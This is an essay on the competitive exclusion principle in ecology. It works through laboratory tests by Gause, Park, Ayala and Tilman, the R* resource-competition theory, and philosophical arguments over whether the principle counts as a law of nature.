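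This coexistence depended on where the first plants stood, and it never happened on square grids with an odd number of cells along each side. The model is a logical counterexample to any version of the principle that claims exclusion without exception, as the biologist Darlington's did. But it gives little reason to expect the weaker plant to survive in a meadow, where seeds do not land in exactly the right places.

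To exclude such cases, Kalmykov and Kalmykov proposed a much stricter principle. It applies only if every individual of the weaker species loses a direct conflict with a member of the fittest species whenever it tries to use a limiting resource. All else being equal, the weaker species will then die out. They accepted that nature very rarely meets this condition, and thought its rarity removed the contradiction between the principle and the diversity of life.

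The stricter principle removes the contradiction, but it is almost trivial, because organisms that never obtain something they need will obviously die out. It also fails to cover some of the best examples of exclusion. When two bacterial strains compete for glucose in a stirred vessel, the weaker strain keeps taking up glucose until it disappears. It loses because it gets slightly too little, even though its cells often get glucose without any contest.

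The principle becomes empty when its conditions amount to saying that the weaker species will not survive, or when nobody can check them without knowing the outcome. Adding conditions does not in itself make it empty, since every theorem has them. The R* theorem avoids both faults. An ecologist can measure b and m by growing each species alone at different resource levels, and the same measurements show whether growth is close to linear. The theorem's conclusion is also far from obvious, because the species that grows faster when food is plentiful may be the one that dies out.

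Pásztor and Meszéna, in *Stable laws in a changing world*, regard competitive exclusion as a deduction from conditions that biologists can verify, especially that populations can grow exponentially and that something must limit their growth. This classification seems right, but those two conditions are not enough to prove the theorem about resources, because the cycling predators satisfy both and still coexist on one prey.

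No observation can refute the theorem, but whether a particular vessel or lake meets its assumptions is an empirical question that the theorem can help answer. Suppose both species in our first example persist in a vessel, contrary to the prediction. If growth were linear, the environment constant and the resource their only connection, R would have to average 0.2 over a long period for species 1 to break even and 0.3 for species 2. R cannot have two different averages over the same period, so at least one of these assumptions must be false in that vessel. If the ecologist finds that R averages 0.3, species 2 is behaving as expected, and she should look for whatever makes species 1 need more of the resource than it did when grown alone.

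## Experiments that measured the competitors before mixing them

The best-known experiments on competition differ a good deal in how open they are to the charge of circularity. In some, the experimenters could explain the winner only afterwards, but in others they had measured each species alone and could predict which would win and under what conditions neither would.

### Gause's *Paramecium*

In Gause's cultures, *Paramecium aurelia* always drove *Paramecium caudatum* to extinction. The Lotka–Volterra equations can easily describe this outcome, but Gause did not think describing it was enough. Pâslaru (2022), in *Laws of Ecology and Their Promise of Explanations*, quotes his complaint that the equations "do not throw any real light on the underlying factors" that control growth. Gause trusted a deduction from the equations only if a direct study of those factors confirmed it "through entirely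 different methods".

Gause therefore measured how fast each species grew, how much food it ate relative to the other, and how well it tolerated the waste products of the bacteria that both species fed on. *P. caudatum* grew faster, but *P. aurelia* tolerated the waste better. He concluded that the winner depended on whether rapid use of food or resistance to waste was decisive. Pâslaru points out that Gause made no specific prediction about which species would win.

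This leaves some room for circular reasoning. If *P. aurelia* wins, waste was decisive, and if *P. caudatum* wins, food was. To rule that out, an experimenter has to know how much each trait is worth. Suppose that well-fed *P. caudatum* grows at 1.0 − 0.5w a day, where w is the concentration of waste, and well-fed *P. aurelia* at 0.8 − 0.2w. (These figures are invented.) The two rates are equal when

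1.0 − 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.2w, so w ≈ 0.67

The experimenter can now make two predictions that could prove false. The first is that *P. caudatum* will gain on *P. aurelia* if she changes the medium often enough to keep the waste below 0.67, and the second is that *P. aurelia* will gain if she lets the waste rise above that level.

### Park's flour beetles

Park had even less information beforehand about his flour beetles. He chose two species of one genus, *Tribolium*, because of Darwin's remark about the struggle between close relatives. He could not always predict which species would die out, but the experiments he published in 1948, 1954 and 1957 repeatedly confirmed that one of them would.

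Park was uneasy about this. *Park's Tribolium competition experiments* (Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues, 2003) quotes his 1957 warning that the conclusion "runs the risk of becoming dogma" and his hope that somebody would find exceptions. His last experiment, published with P. H. Leslie and D. B. Mertz in 1968, may have produced one. Of 25 mixed cultures, 24 lost a species. The remaining culture began with 4 *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum* and still contained both species when the experiment ended after 960 days, or more than 30 generations. Leslie, Park and Mertz could not explain this result and concluded, with apparent reluctance, that they had not observed coexistence.

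Edmunds and colleagues suggest that *T. castaneum* and *T. confusum* had coexisted. They built a model that counts larvae, pupae and adults separately, and found that for some parameter values either species can eliminate the other, or both can persist in a two-step cycle, depending on the starting numbers. They took most of the parameters from later experiments on *T. castaneum* and did not fit the model to the 1968 counts, so they showed only that coexistence was possible. The starting ratio alone cannot explain the outcome, because a culture that also began at one to eight, with 8 *T. castaneum* and 64 *T. confusum*, had lost its *T. castaneum* by day 510.

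The model also raises a doubt about the 24 exclusions. The beetles affect each other mainly through cannibalism and predation. Larvae and adults eat the eggs of both species, and adults also eat the pupae. Researchers did not fully recognise how much this mattered until 1970, by which time Park's beetles were a standard example of two species that could not share one food. But because the beetles eat each other's young, one species might exclude the other even if flour were unlimited, so the proofs about shared resources do not apply to them.

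### Fruit flies that refuted the equations

The numbers behind Ayala's 1969 claim to have refuted the principle appear in a later paper, Ayala, Gilpin and Ehrenfeld (1973), in *Competition Between Species*. *Drosophila pseudoobscura* averaged 664 flies when alone and *Drosophila serrata* 1,251. Together they settled at 252 and 278. If the Lotka–Volterra equations hold, the competition coefficients must be

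α = (664 − 252)/278 ≈ 1.48

β = (1251 − 278)/252 ≈ 3.86

Their product is about 5.7, and a stable mixture requires a product below 1.

Ayala had calculated the competition coefficients from the mixture itself. Coefficients calculated this way can make the equations predict stable coexistence only if the two species' populations in the mixture, each divided by that species' carrying capacity, add up to more than one. In Ayala's mixture these fractions were 0.38 and 0.22, which add up to 0.60. The equations therefore cannot fit these flies, even with coefficients chosen after seeing the result, unless the mixture was unstable, as Borowsky claimed.

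By 1973 Ayala and colleagues had results from eight combinations of species and strains. All eight coexisted, and in seven the product of the coefficients was above 1. Some failures were clearer than others. In one combination of *D. nebulosa* and *D. serrata*, the shares added up to 0.34, which is far too low. In the combination the researchers later studied most closely, *D. pseudoobscura* with one strain of *D. willistoni*, the shares added up to 0.98, and the standard errors are large enough that the true sum could easily be 1.

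Ayala and colleagues also explain why earlier experiments had not shown the equations to be wrong. When one competitor is clearly superior, the other disappears so quickly that the experimenter gets only a few counts, each with a large error, and can always find coefficients that fit. A good fit to a quick extinction is therefore weak evidence for the equations, including in the early laboratory exclusions. Pairs that coexist are a much harder test.

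### "Given enough time"

Ranganath and Krishnamurthy (1973), in *Competitive coexistence is not an invalidation but an extension*, defended the principle against Ayala by restating it to apply to forms with "identical functional status", meaning the same relations to food, temperature and everything else around them. In their version, a form that is less efficient by any amount will be eliminated "given enough time". *D. serrata* wins at 25 °C and loses at 19 °C, while both species persist at 23.5 °C. They suggested that Ayala had not waited long enough at 23.5 °C.

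They also wrote that nobody can predict how long an elimination will take without running the experiment. In their own cultures, *Drosophila nasuta* always eliminated *Drosophila neonasuta*, but this took about seven weeks when both strains lacked a certain kind of genetic variation and up to 27 weeks when both had it. If nobody can know the wait in advance, this defence makes the principle untestable, just as Hardin's "ultimately" did.

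The suggestion about 23.5 °C is still sensible. If one fly wins in the warm and the other in the cool, the advantage has to switch at some temperature in between. Near that temperature, the two could be so evenly matched that exclusion would take years, or they could be coexisting stably. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities without waiting years by varying the starting proportions. Evenly matched flies will stay roughly at the proportions they started with, while flies that coexist stably will return to the same proportions whether they start above or below them.

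Ayala and colleagues did this with *D. pseudoobscura* and *D. willistoni* at 21.5 °C. They started three populations of 1,000 flies, with *D. pseudoobscura* making up 20 percent of the first, 50 percent of the second and 80 percent of the third. The proportions converged quickly, and from about day 90 until the end of the year, some 15 generations in all, *D. pseudoobscura* fluctuated around 38 percent. In a separate trial, they put 60 *D. pseudoobscura* with 1,200 *D. willistoni*. After a week of survival and breeding, the 60 had increased to an average of 86. Because *D. pseudoobscura* increases when it makes up only about 5 percent of the flies, more time would not have eliminated it.

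This answers the appeal to more time for *D. willistoni*, but not for *D. serrata*, the species in Ayala's original claim. Borowsky's objection was a better kind than Ranganath and Krishnamurthy's, because anyone with a steadier incubator could check whether temperature changes were to blame. According to *Criteria for the Validation or Invalidation of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Ayala replied to him.

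### Predicting a year from a week

The 1973 experiments went further than Ayala's first ones because they used short trials to predict a long-term outcome. The researchers put the two fly species together in many different starting numbers. For each bottle, they counted the adults that survived one week and added the flies that later emerged from eggs laid that week. This gave the weekly change in both species at each starting point. They then fitted eleven sets of equations to 19 of these points, all with both species present, and used each set to predict what the long-running populations should look like.

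| | *D. willistoni* alone | *D. pseudoobscura* alone | *D. willistoni* in mixture | *D. pseudoobscura* in mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1,421 | 772 | 657 | 399 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 1,277 | 800 | 237 | 687 |
| Best alternative | 1,332 | 791 | 616 | 441 |

The Lotka–Volterra equations fit each species alone reasonably well but fit the mixture badly, predicting that the wrong species would be more common. Other equations did worse. One set gave *D. willistoni* a carrying capacity of nearly 14,000, and another had no equilibrium.

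The model that the researchers judged best changes one thing. The growth rate per head of species 1 becomes

r₁[1 − (N₁/K₁)^θ − αN₂/K₁]

If θ is 1, these are the Lotka–Volterra equations. If θ is less than 1, the first members of a species slow its growth more than later ones do. With θ at 0.5, for example, a population at a quarter of its carrying capacity grows at only half its maximum per-capita rate, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

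This is enough to explain how the flies can coexist at such low numbers. In the mixture, *D. willistoni* stands at 0.46 of its carrying capacity. Under the Lotka–Volterra equations, its rivals must account for the remaining 0.54 of the limit on its growth, so each *D. pseudoobscura* must count as about 1.91 *D. willistoni*. That is slightly too high for coexistence, which requires a value below 1421/772, or about 1.84. With θ at 0.5, *D. willistoni* accounts for 0.68 of the limit itself, so its rivals need to supply only 0.32 and each counts as about 1.14. The threshold is still 1.84, because θ makes no difference to a species that is very rare. Each species can therefore still increase when rare, and the results contradict the assumption that every extra individual slows growth by the same amount.

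Gilpin and Justice had built a similar model in 1972 from Ayala's earlier data. The 1973 version made predictions that could have failed, but the agreement in the table makes the model look somewhat better than it was. The researchers picked the best of eleven models partly by how well it matched the long-term numbers. They also left out an earlier set of trials, run by a different person, because its results were inconsistent with the later ones. When they included all the usable points, every model they could fit did worse. The Lotka–Volterra equations did worse than the best alternatives on both sets of data.

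Nobody had established what limited these flies. The two species shared a bottle and a food medium, but in the year-long mixtures about 69 percent of adult *D. pseudoobscura* survived each week, compared with 55 percent of adult *D. willistoni*, which made up for it by producing more young. Perhaps crowding among adults limited one species more, and a shortage of food for larvae limited the other more. If so, giving extra food only to the larvae should help one species much more than the other, and the flies would have two limiting factors between them. If both species were limited by larval food alone, and affected each other only by eating it, their recovery from rarity would be a serious problem for the principle.

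### Two diatoms measured alone

In 1977 David Tilman published experiments on two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. He measured how each alga grew on different amounts of phosphate and silicate before predicting what the two would do together, which is why Pâslaru uses the experiments as his main example of explanation in ecology. Tilman so knew how to give one species an advantage over the other. Darwin had written that if we tried to imagine doing this, we should probably not know what to do in a single instance, and Hardin had used the remark to support his argument from ignorance.

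One of the models Tilman used was the Monod equation, in which growth per head levels off as the nutrient becomes plentiful:

rR/(K + R)

R is the concentration of the nutrient, r is the maximum growth rate, and K here is the concentration at which growth reaches half its maximum. (It is not a carrying capacity.) If the experimenter replaces a fraction m of the culture each day, a population holds steady when its growth equals m. Solving for R gives the species' R*:

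R* = mK/(r − m)

The equation predicts how the ranking of the two species changes with the flow rate. In an illustrative case (the figures are not Tilman's), one alga has r = 1 a day and K = 1, and its rival has r = 0.8 and K = 0.5. If a quarter of the culture is replaced each day (m = 0.25), the first alga's R* is 0.33 and the rival's is 0.23, so the rival should win although its maximum growth rate is lower. At m = 0.6, both have an R* of 1.5. At m = 0.7, the first alga's R* is 2.3 and the rival's is 3.5, so the first should win. Measuring r and K for each alga grown alone is therefore enough to predict that the winner will change when the flow rate passes 0.6 a day.

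Tilman assumed that when an alga needs two nutrients, its growth depends only on the one in shorter supply relative to its needs. *Asterionella* grows better than *Cyclotella* when phosphate is scarce, and *Cyclotella* grows better when silicate is scarce. Suppose that *Asterionella* needs 80 units of silicate for every unit of phosphate and *Cyclotella* needs 10 (again, figures for illustration). If the medium supplies 200 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, both algae run short of phosphate first, and *Asterionella* should win. If it supplies 5, both run short of silicate first, and *Cyclotella* should win. If it supplies 40, *Asterionella* runs short of silicate and *Cyclotella* runs short of phosphate. Each is then limited by the nutrient it is worse at using, so it limits its own growth more than its rival's, and both should persist.

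Tilman predicted that *Asterionella* would dominate where phosphate is short, *Cyclotella* would dominate where silicate is short, and both would be present in between. He repeated the predictions with a different model, in which growth depends on the nutrients stored inside the cell instead of those in the water. He wanted to know how well "single species physiological information can predict the outcome of competition".

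In one culture where phosphate was limiting, he started with about 1,000 cells of each alga per millilitre. After 24 days a one-millilitre sample contained more than 10,000 cells of *Asterionella* and none of *Cyclotella*. That does not prove that the last *Cyclotella* had gone. If three cells per millilitre were left on average, about one sample in twenty would contain none:

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

*Cyclotella* probably fell from 1,000 cells per millilitre to fewer than three in less than a month, while its rival multiplied tenfold.

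Tilman counted a species as dominant once it made up 95 percent of the cells. This is a practical rule, but it makes coexistence easier to report than exclusion. To go from half of the cells to 95 percent in 24 days, a species has to outgrow its rival by

ln 19/24 ≈ 0.12 a day

A culture in which one alga gained on the other by only 0.05 a day would still look mixed at that point, because it would need about 59 days to cross the threshold. The cultures in which one alga took over are therefore stronger evidence than the mixed ones. Making each alga rare in turn and checking whether it recovers would be a stricter test of the middle zone.

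The phosphate culture comes close to the experiment that Hardin thought impossible. Tilman had grown each alga alone, which gave him grounds for saying that phosphate limited both, and he had predicted which would win. If *Cyclotella* had recovered whenever it became rare in that medium, he could not simply have assumed a hidden difference in the two species' needs, because he had already measured those needs.

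The laboratory measurements also accounted for over 70 percent of the variation in the relative abundance of the two diatoms along a natural gradient of silicate and phosphate in Lake Michigan. This is a good result for a lake, which has currents, grazing animals and many other algae. But it is weaker evidence about exclusion than the flask experiments, because anything else that changed along the gradient could have helped produce the pattern.

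### A reversal predicted from temperature

The winning species in Ayala's fly experiments changed between 19 °C and 25 °C, but he found this out by mixing the flies. Researchers later predicted a similar reversal in diatoms. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* describes how they acclimatised *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna* to temperatures from 8 °C to 24 °C and measured how each grew on silicate. From these measurements they predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20 °C and the reverse above it. Both predictions were correct, and the model's predictions of cell numbers and nutrient levels during competition were also close to those observed.

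A supporter of the principle who explains away every failure would find this hard to match. She would have to correctly predict the winner at each temperature and the temperature at which the winner changes, and she could do neither by vaguely appealing to unnoticed differences.

At 20 °C itself the researchers had measured no significant difference between the two algae, yet *Synedra* won. This resembles the reasoning that Hardin's critics disliked, except that here a hidden difference explains an extinction instead of a survival. It is quite plausible in this case. Competition adds up a small advantage day after day, so it can reveal a difference that is lost in the errors of short growth measurements. If *Synedra* grew faster by 0.03 a day, and the researchers could measure growth only to within 0.05, they would see no difference. In a mixed culture *Synedra* would still go from half the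 cells to 95 percent in

ln 19/0.03 ≈ 98 days

But the measurements gave no reason to expect *Synedra* rather than *Asterionella* to win at 20 °C, so the result there should not count as a successful prediction. The researchers could turn it into a test by measuring growth at 20 °C more precisely to see whether *Synedra* is slightly better at using silicate.

### Counting the successes

A single experiment could be a lucky choice, so it matters how often such predictions succeed. Tilman (1981), in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, tested all six pairs of the four species and reported that the results "often agreed" with his predictions. The agreement was incomplete, as we would expect if the predictions could fail.

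The German biologist Ulrich Sommer (1994) described theory and evidence on competition between planktonic algae as "largely consistent", but one of his own findings was not what the theory had led him to expect. Brighter light and longer days caused similar shifts in which species dominated, so he could describe the light simply by the total dose per day. Ecologists could correct this error about how algae respond to light without giving up the idea that a shared limiting factor leads to exclusion.

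In the most thorough count, published in 2005, T. E. Miller and colleagues reviewed 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's publications of 1980 and 1982 and found that only 26 contained well-designed tests. Those 26 studies tested the theory's predictions 42 times, and about three-quarters of the tests supported it. The prediction that the dominant species changes with the ratio of the nutrients was the best supported, holding in 13 of 16 tests. The search covered only papers that cited those later publications, so it left out Tilman's own experiments of 1977.

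The count was less impressive for R*, with eight articles supporting the prediction that the species with the lowest R* wins and five not supporting it. *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007), whose authors knew some of the five unfavourable studies well, reviewed the same 13 articles and judged that 12 supported the prediction and that the conditions in the other made it unsuitable as a test. The paper added that the literature on microbes and aquatic life contained many more experiments with the predicted result.

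Ecologists can properly discard a test whose conditions were wrong. The R* prediction applies only when one resource limits both species, so an experiment in which a second nutrient ran out doesn't test it. But that would explain only one of the changes. If the original eight articles still count in favour, the recount moved four articles from one side to the other, so two groups of ecologists read the same results in opposite ways. Both groups also knew the results when they decided what each article showed. The classification would be more convincing if referees who could see only the methods had first decided which experiments were proper tests and what the theory predicted for each.

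Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007) replied in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis* that they too had found that most of the well-conducted experiments supported the theory. Their main complaint was that the experiments were too few and too similar. Most took place in laboratories or small experimental systems and used freshwater algae or other organisms that make their own food. Hardly anyone had tested the theory's predictions about the rates at which resources arrive and species consume them.

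So the two sides disagree less than their totals suggest, and according to the recount, strong support comes only from bacteria and plankton. With these organisms, an experimenter can mix the medium, keep everything else out and watch dozens of generations in a few weeks. We can infer little from the success rate of such experiments about how often the same prediction would hold for finches or forest trees, where it is hard to measure what limits each species when it lives alone.

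A tally of R* predictions also combines two kinds of failure that mean different things for the principle. If the species predicted to lose wins, the measurements or the growth model were wrong, but one competitor has still excluded the other. If both species persist and each recovers when rare, although one resource limits both, exclusion has failed. Miller and colleagues were testing Tilman's theory rather than Hardin's maxim, so they had no reason to separate the two kinds of failure. Using their figures as evidence about competitive exclusion would require checking how many species remained at the end of each experiment that went against the theory.

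## Whether a principle with exceptions can be a law

Ecologists have often found similar species living together where they expected one to displace the other. On the traditional view, a rule of thumb can have such exceptions but a law of nature cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), philosophers long took a law to be a true statement that holds everywhere, does not follow from logic alone, and supports claims about what would happen in situations that may never arise.

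A law, unlike a coincidence, supports claims about what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose every pond in a county happens to contain only one species of water flea. That gives no reason to think that a second species would die out if someone added it tomorrow. The competitive exclusion principle is supposed to give such a reason. A law also can't be true by logic alone, which rules out theorems, so the R* theorem is not a law in this sense, however widely it applies.

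Few statements outside physics meet all these requirements. The generalization that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy has exceptions, but it still helps people predict and prevent the disease. Some philosophers conclude that biology has no laws and therefore no real explanations. Others conclude that explanations don't need laws. A third group accepts laws that hold *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal").

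### False or empty

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes two meanings of "other things being equal." One is that other factors stay constant, as when warming a gas expands it if the pressure, for example, doesn't change. The stricter meaning is that other factors are absent. Planets move in ellipses only if no force besides the sun's gravity acts on them, and even a constant disturbance would spoil the ellipse. The competitive exclusion principle needs the stricter meaning, because a fish that eats water fleas at a constant rate might still affect whether two species of them persist.

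Scientists can sometimes list every disturbance that must be absent for a generalization to hold, but often they cannot. No finite list, for example, covers everything that might stop a bird from flying. Marc Lange described the resulting dilemma in 1993 and credited it to Carl Hempel. The claim that two species that share one food cannot coexist is false as it stands, because two predators can persist on one prey whose numbers cycle. If an ecologist adds "unless something interferes" but cannot say what would count as interference, the claim becomes a tautology, since she could attribute any case of coexistence to interference.

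Lange compares this to someone who says she can run a four-minute mile and adds a new exception after each failure, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that her claim does not commit her to anything.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to avoid the dilemma by treating the clause as a promise to explain every failure of the law by some factor for which there is evidence apart from the failure itself. The runner could keep this promise by showing that the track was flooded. Ecologists keep it when they show that two coexisting species eat different things.

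The promise to explain every exception by something that can be checked independently is too easy to keep. John Earman and John Roberts applied it to the claim that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball does not, but a chemist can explain why from its molecular structure, which she can examine independently. She can do the same for every ball that fails to conduct, even though shape has nothing to do with conductivity. An ecologist could likewise defend the claim that species whose names begin with the same letter exclude each other, by finding a good reason for every pair that coexists.

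So a defender of the principle also has to show that sharing a limiting factor affects the outcome of competition. Tilman's experiments with diatoms are good evidence that it does, because the outcome depended on whether the same nutrient limited both species.

### Accidents of evolution

Even a biological generalization without exceptions might not be a law. In 1995 the philosopher John Beatty argued that every generalization about living things either describes an outcome of evolution, which could have been different, or is true because of physics or chemistry and so is not a law of biology.

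Raerinne (2011) points out in *Generalizations and Models in Ecology* that Mendel's rules of inheritance apply to nearly all sexually reproducing organisms but depend on the evolution of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. If a different mechanism had evolved, the rules might have been false. Raerinne (2013) calls this dependence "strong contingency" and concludes that such regularities are at most accidental truths. He uses "weak contingency" for the separate problem that biological regularities have exceptions.

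Weber (1999), in *The Aim and Structure of Ecological Theory*, used a distinction from C. Kenneth Waters to reply that evolution does not alter the competitive exclusion principle. Evolution determined which animals have blood vessels containing a lot of elastin, a stretchy protein, but it did not determine that such vessels expand when the pressure inside them rises. Likewise, evolution might give one of two competing algae a new source of phosphorus, so that they no longer compete completely. The principle would then stop applying to those two algae, but it would still hold for species that do compete completely.

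Weber's reply works, but the same argument may apply to truths outside biology. The R* theorem holds for anything that multiplies and uses up what it needs, and Hardin could illustrate the principle with two bank accounts, whose arithmetic evolution cannot alter either. Weber needs a version of the principle that evolution cannot change but that observations of organisms could refute if it is to be a law of biology.

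### Weber's case for a law

Weber's argument, as Eliot and Pâslaru quote and describe it, has these steps:

- The principle is that "species with insufficiently differentiated fundamental niches cannot coexist at equilibrium".
- This is a causal regularity. Under the right conditions a community of two such species has to be unstable, "by causal necessity".
- It has exceptions. A predator may keep both species too scarce to compete, or something may repeatedly reduce their numbers before competition has finished.
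- Ecological theory specifies such exceptions in advance, so the principle does not need an open-ended escape clause.
- The list of exceptions may be incomplete, but theory supplies "an abstract scheme" that covers them all. Only someone who thinks that explaining an event means deducing it from laws would require more.

The first step is circular if "insufficiently differentiated" just means too similar to coexist. Weber can avoid this by using the Lotka–Volterra equations to calculate beforehand how much species must differ to coexist.

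The words "at equilibrium" restrict the principle to populations that settle at steady numbers, as Armstrong and McGehee had proposed, so predators that coexist only because their prey's numbers cycle are no longer exceptions.

The strongest argument that the competitive exclusion principle is testable despite its exceptions is that ecologists can sometimes identify those exceptions in advance. Suppose two barnacle species compete for space, and an ecologist knows that storms repeatedly clear barnacles from an exposed shore but not from a sheltered bay. She can predict, before visiting, that the weaker competitor may persist on the shore but should disappear from the bay. If it persists in the bay too, she was wrong about something. Exceptions invoked only after a prediction fails don't let anyone predict where the principle will hold.

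Weber may also be right that the list need not be complete. Lange argues that scientists can leave out disturbances too rare to matter for their purposes. Economists do not have to mention that a comet might stop prices from falling when supply increases. Scientists can also leave out cases their science is not meant to cover. For example, biologists don't count an island crowded with chicken farms as a counterexample to the rule that larger islands tend to have more species. An ecologist could similarly ignore a zookeeper who replaces the losing species every week.

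But Weber's abstract scheme has to exclude some possible exceptions. If it covers anything that lets a species avoid displacement, no observation could count against the principle, as in the runner example. If it covers only things that give the species different limiting factors or interrupt competition, then an ecologist who finds neither where a species has avoided displacement has evidence against the principle.

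### Eliot's objections

Eliot replies that anticipating some exceptions is not enough, because the kind of causal regularity Weber wants requires ecologists to specify all of them. He adds cases where resources are not scarce, where growth responds non-linearly to crowding, or where two species are functionally identical.

Eliot also doubts that ecologists know, even tacitly, when the principle fails. In Park's beetle experiments, the time to extinction ranged from 180 to 1,470 days, and Park could not explain, even afterwards, why one species had died out rather than the other. Silvertown's limestone plants and Kullberg's algae coexisted for unknown reasons. Eliot argues that if ecologists understood all the exceptions, they would not still be testing particular communities to see whether the principle holds.

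The continued testing is weak evidence, because even an engineer who fully understands mechanics tests bridges to learn the state of each one. The unexplained cases are better evidence, although what Park could not explain was which beetle would win. Only Silvertown and Kullberg found species coexisting and could not say which kind of exception applied.

Eliot also objects that the qualifications meant to fix the principle have exceptions of their own. According to Tilman's model, two species with exactly the same R* can coexist on one resource. Eliot points out that disease, predators or an oil spill may still prevent them from coexisting. He compares this to plugging a leaking dam with a plug that also leaks.

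Exact ties are a poor example of coexistence, but the objection also applies to better examples, such as two algae limited by different nutrients. An oil spill could kill one or both, so the patch does not guarantee that both persist.

This matters less for the principle than Eliot suggests, because the principle only rules out coexistence between certain species. Suppose the amended principle is that two species cannot coexist unless different nutrients limit them. If different nutrients limit two algae and an oil spill kills one, the amended principle is still true, because it doesn't imply that they will coexist. It would be false if two species coexisted although the same nutrient limited both, which would show that an exception was missing. An exception that doesn't guarantee coexistence is a problem only if ecologists also want to predict when species will coexist.

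Eliot also questions what Weber gains by calling the principle a law. People want ecology to have laws mainly because physicists can deduce so much from theirs, so if Weber gives up deduction, he gives up most of the reason for wanting a law. Eliot cites the ecologist Bob O'Hara, who was optimistic about generalizations in ecology but thought that calling them laws gave them undeserved standing. Raerinne goes further in his 2011 dissertation and calls the debate about ecological laws a red herring. On his account, a generalization can explain an outcome, whether or not it is a law, if it still holds when someone changes one of its variables. By this standard, an ecologist who changes the ratio of silicate to phosphate and correctly predicts the new winner has explained the outcome.

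### Explanation by constraints and trade-offs

Eliot thinks Tilman's broader theory explains plant communities without relying on laws. In this theory, R* values follow from more basic facts about how each plant divides its tissue among leaves, stems, roots and seeds. Annual plants put 50 to 70 percent of their biomass into leaves, and slow-growing woody plants only 1 to 6 percent. A plant with more leaves grows faster but has less biomass for roots to collect nutrients or a stem to reach the light.

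A simplified example shows how this affects competition. Suppose a plant consists only of leaves and roots, and its growth equals the smaller of two quantities: the light its leaves collect and the nitrogen its roots collect. A site offers 4 units of light and 1 of nitrogen. A plant with 20 percent leaves grows at 0.8, because it collects

0.2 × 4 = 0.8 of light and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 of nitrogen

A plant with 80 percent leaves collects 3.2 units of light but only 0.2 units of nitrogen, so it grows at a rate of 0.2. At a site with 1 unit of light and 4 of nitrogen, the results are reversed. No single division of tissue between leaves and roots is best at both sites.

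Eliot calls this "channeling explanation". He imagines a space with one dimension for each circumstance that affects plants, such as temperature or light. Physical limits and trade-offs make some regions of the space uninhabitable, and vegetation can develop only through the channels that remain. Tilman predicted from a few constraints that plants recolonizing bare ground should at first change from short species to tall ones and, where vegetation has grown before, from fast-growing species to slow-growing ones. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, where his group keeps long-term plots, annuals and short-lived perennials usually give way to perennial grasses and then to woody plants, including oak and white pine. Experiments there supported the idea that a trade-off between colonizing new ground and acquiring nutrients controls the early part of this sequence.

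Eliot sees the lack of exceptions to Tilman's theory as a virtue. The theory has none partly because it describes what plants can do, so an oil spill that prevents them from doing it does not refute the theory. But the theory also makes riskier claims. Tilman held that a plant whose form makes it the best competitor at one nutrient supply rate must be worse than plants of other forms at higher and lower rates. Ecologists could refute this by finding a plant that outcompetes the others at every rate.

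Eliot's account explains more than the principle does, but it does not replace the claim about exclusion. Two species that divide their tissue in nearly the same way can both live in the same channel, and the constraints alone do not show that one will displace the other. An ecologist still needs something like Tilman's R* model to show that, and can test the model's predictions for particular species even if Eliot is right that no version of the general principle is known to be true.

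### A strict law

In *Exclusions, Explanations, and Exceptions*, Raerinne and Baedke (2015) argue that the competitive exclusion principle is a strict law that can be tested by observation, and that it does not have many genuine exceptions. Four years earlier, Raerinne had concluded in a dissertation that biology appears to have no laws.

In his dissertation, Raerinne accepts a common view that an exception scientists can explain is not genuine, and so does not refute the generalization. He argues that ecologists can explain exceptions in their own terms, whereas philosophers such as Jerry Fodor had thought that the explanation must usually come from a more basic science. Raerinne's argument helps the case for a strict law, because ecologists could then state its conditions in terms of predators and limiting nutrients, without waiting for chemists to complete the list.

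Explaining an exception to a law does not always save the law. Biologists can explain why penguins don't fly, but it is still false that all birds fly. An explanation saves the law only if it shows that one of the law's own conditions was missing. A defender of a strict exclusion law therefore has to show that two coexisting species were never complete competitors.

Raerinne and Baedke also deny that the principle is a causal law. They call it a coexistence law, the philosophical term for a law about which states, not species, can occur together, such as the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. On this reading, the principle rules out lasting coexistence under complete competition but does not specify what kills the losing species, which might be a shortage of phosphate. The principle can still sharpen the causal question by prompting an ecologist to ask why both species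 persist instead of one displacing the other.

Reading the principle as a law about which states can occur together avoids one of Eliot's objections to Weber, because such a law does not require competitors to be built alike. Waters's causal regularities depend on a shared internal structure, such as the elastin in blood vessels, but nightjars and bats can compete for insects even though their bodies are very different.

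The harder problem is to make the law both strict and testable. An ecologist who adds enough conditions to guarantee exclusion will end up with a theorem, which no observation can refute. To have a law in the traditional sense, she must add fewer conditions, so that the claim could turn out to be false. For example, she might claim that two species of algae will never coexist in a well-stirred vessel with a constant flow if they meet two conditions in earlier tests: only extra phosphate speeds up the growth of each species when it is alone, and neither grows differently in water the other has used. These conditions do not logically guarantee exclusion. A virus that spreads mainly in whichever alga is more common could let both persist, and the tests might miss it. That would be an exception to the law, so the claim is testable, but it may also be false.

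### Two water fleas and a predator

Weber's predator exception is a good case on which to compare the three positions. Suppose two species of water flea eat the same algae, and a predator keeps both so scarce that food never runs short. Their growth rates per head are:

species 1: 0.4 − 0.02P

species 2: 0.3 − 0.02P

P is the number of predators, which eat both species of water flea and increase when there are more of either to eat. Species 1 can hold steady with 20 predators, but species 2 can do so with only 15. Species 1 outgrows species 2 by 0.1 a day whatever the number of predators, so species 2 dies out.

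Coexistence is possible if the predators concentrate on whichever species is commoner. Suppose they catch a rare species only half as readily. With 20 predators, a few individuals of species 2 would grow by

0.3 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.1 a day

With 15 predators, a few individuals of species 1 would grow by 0.25 a day. Each can now recover when rare.

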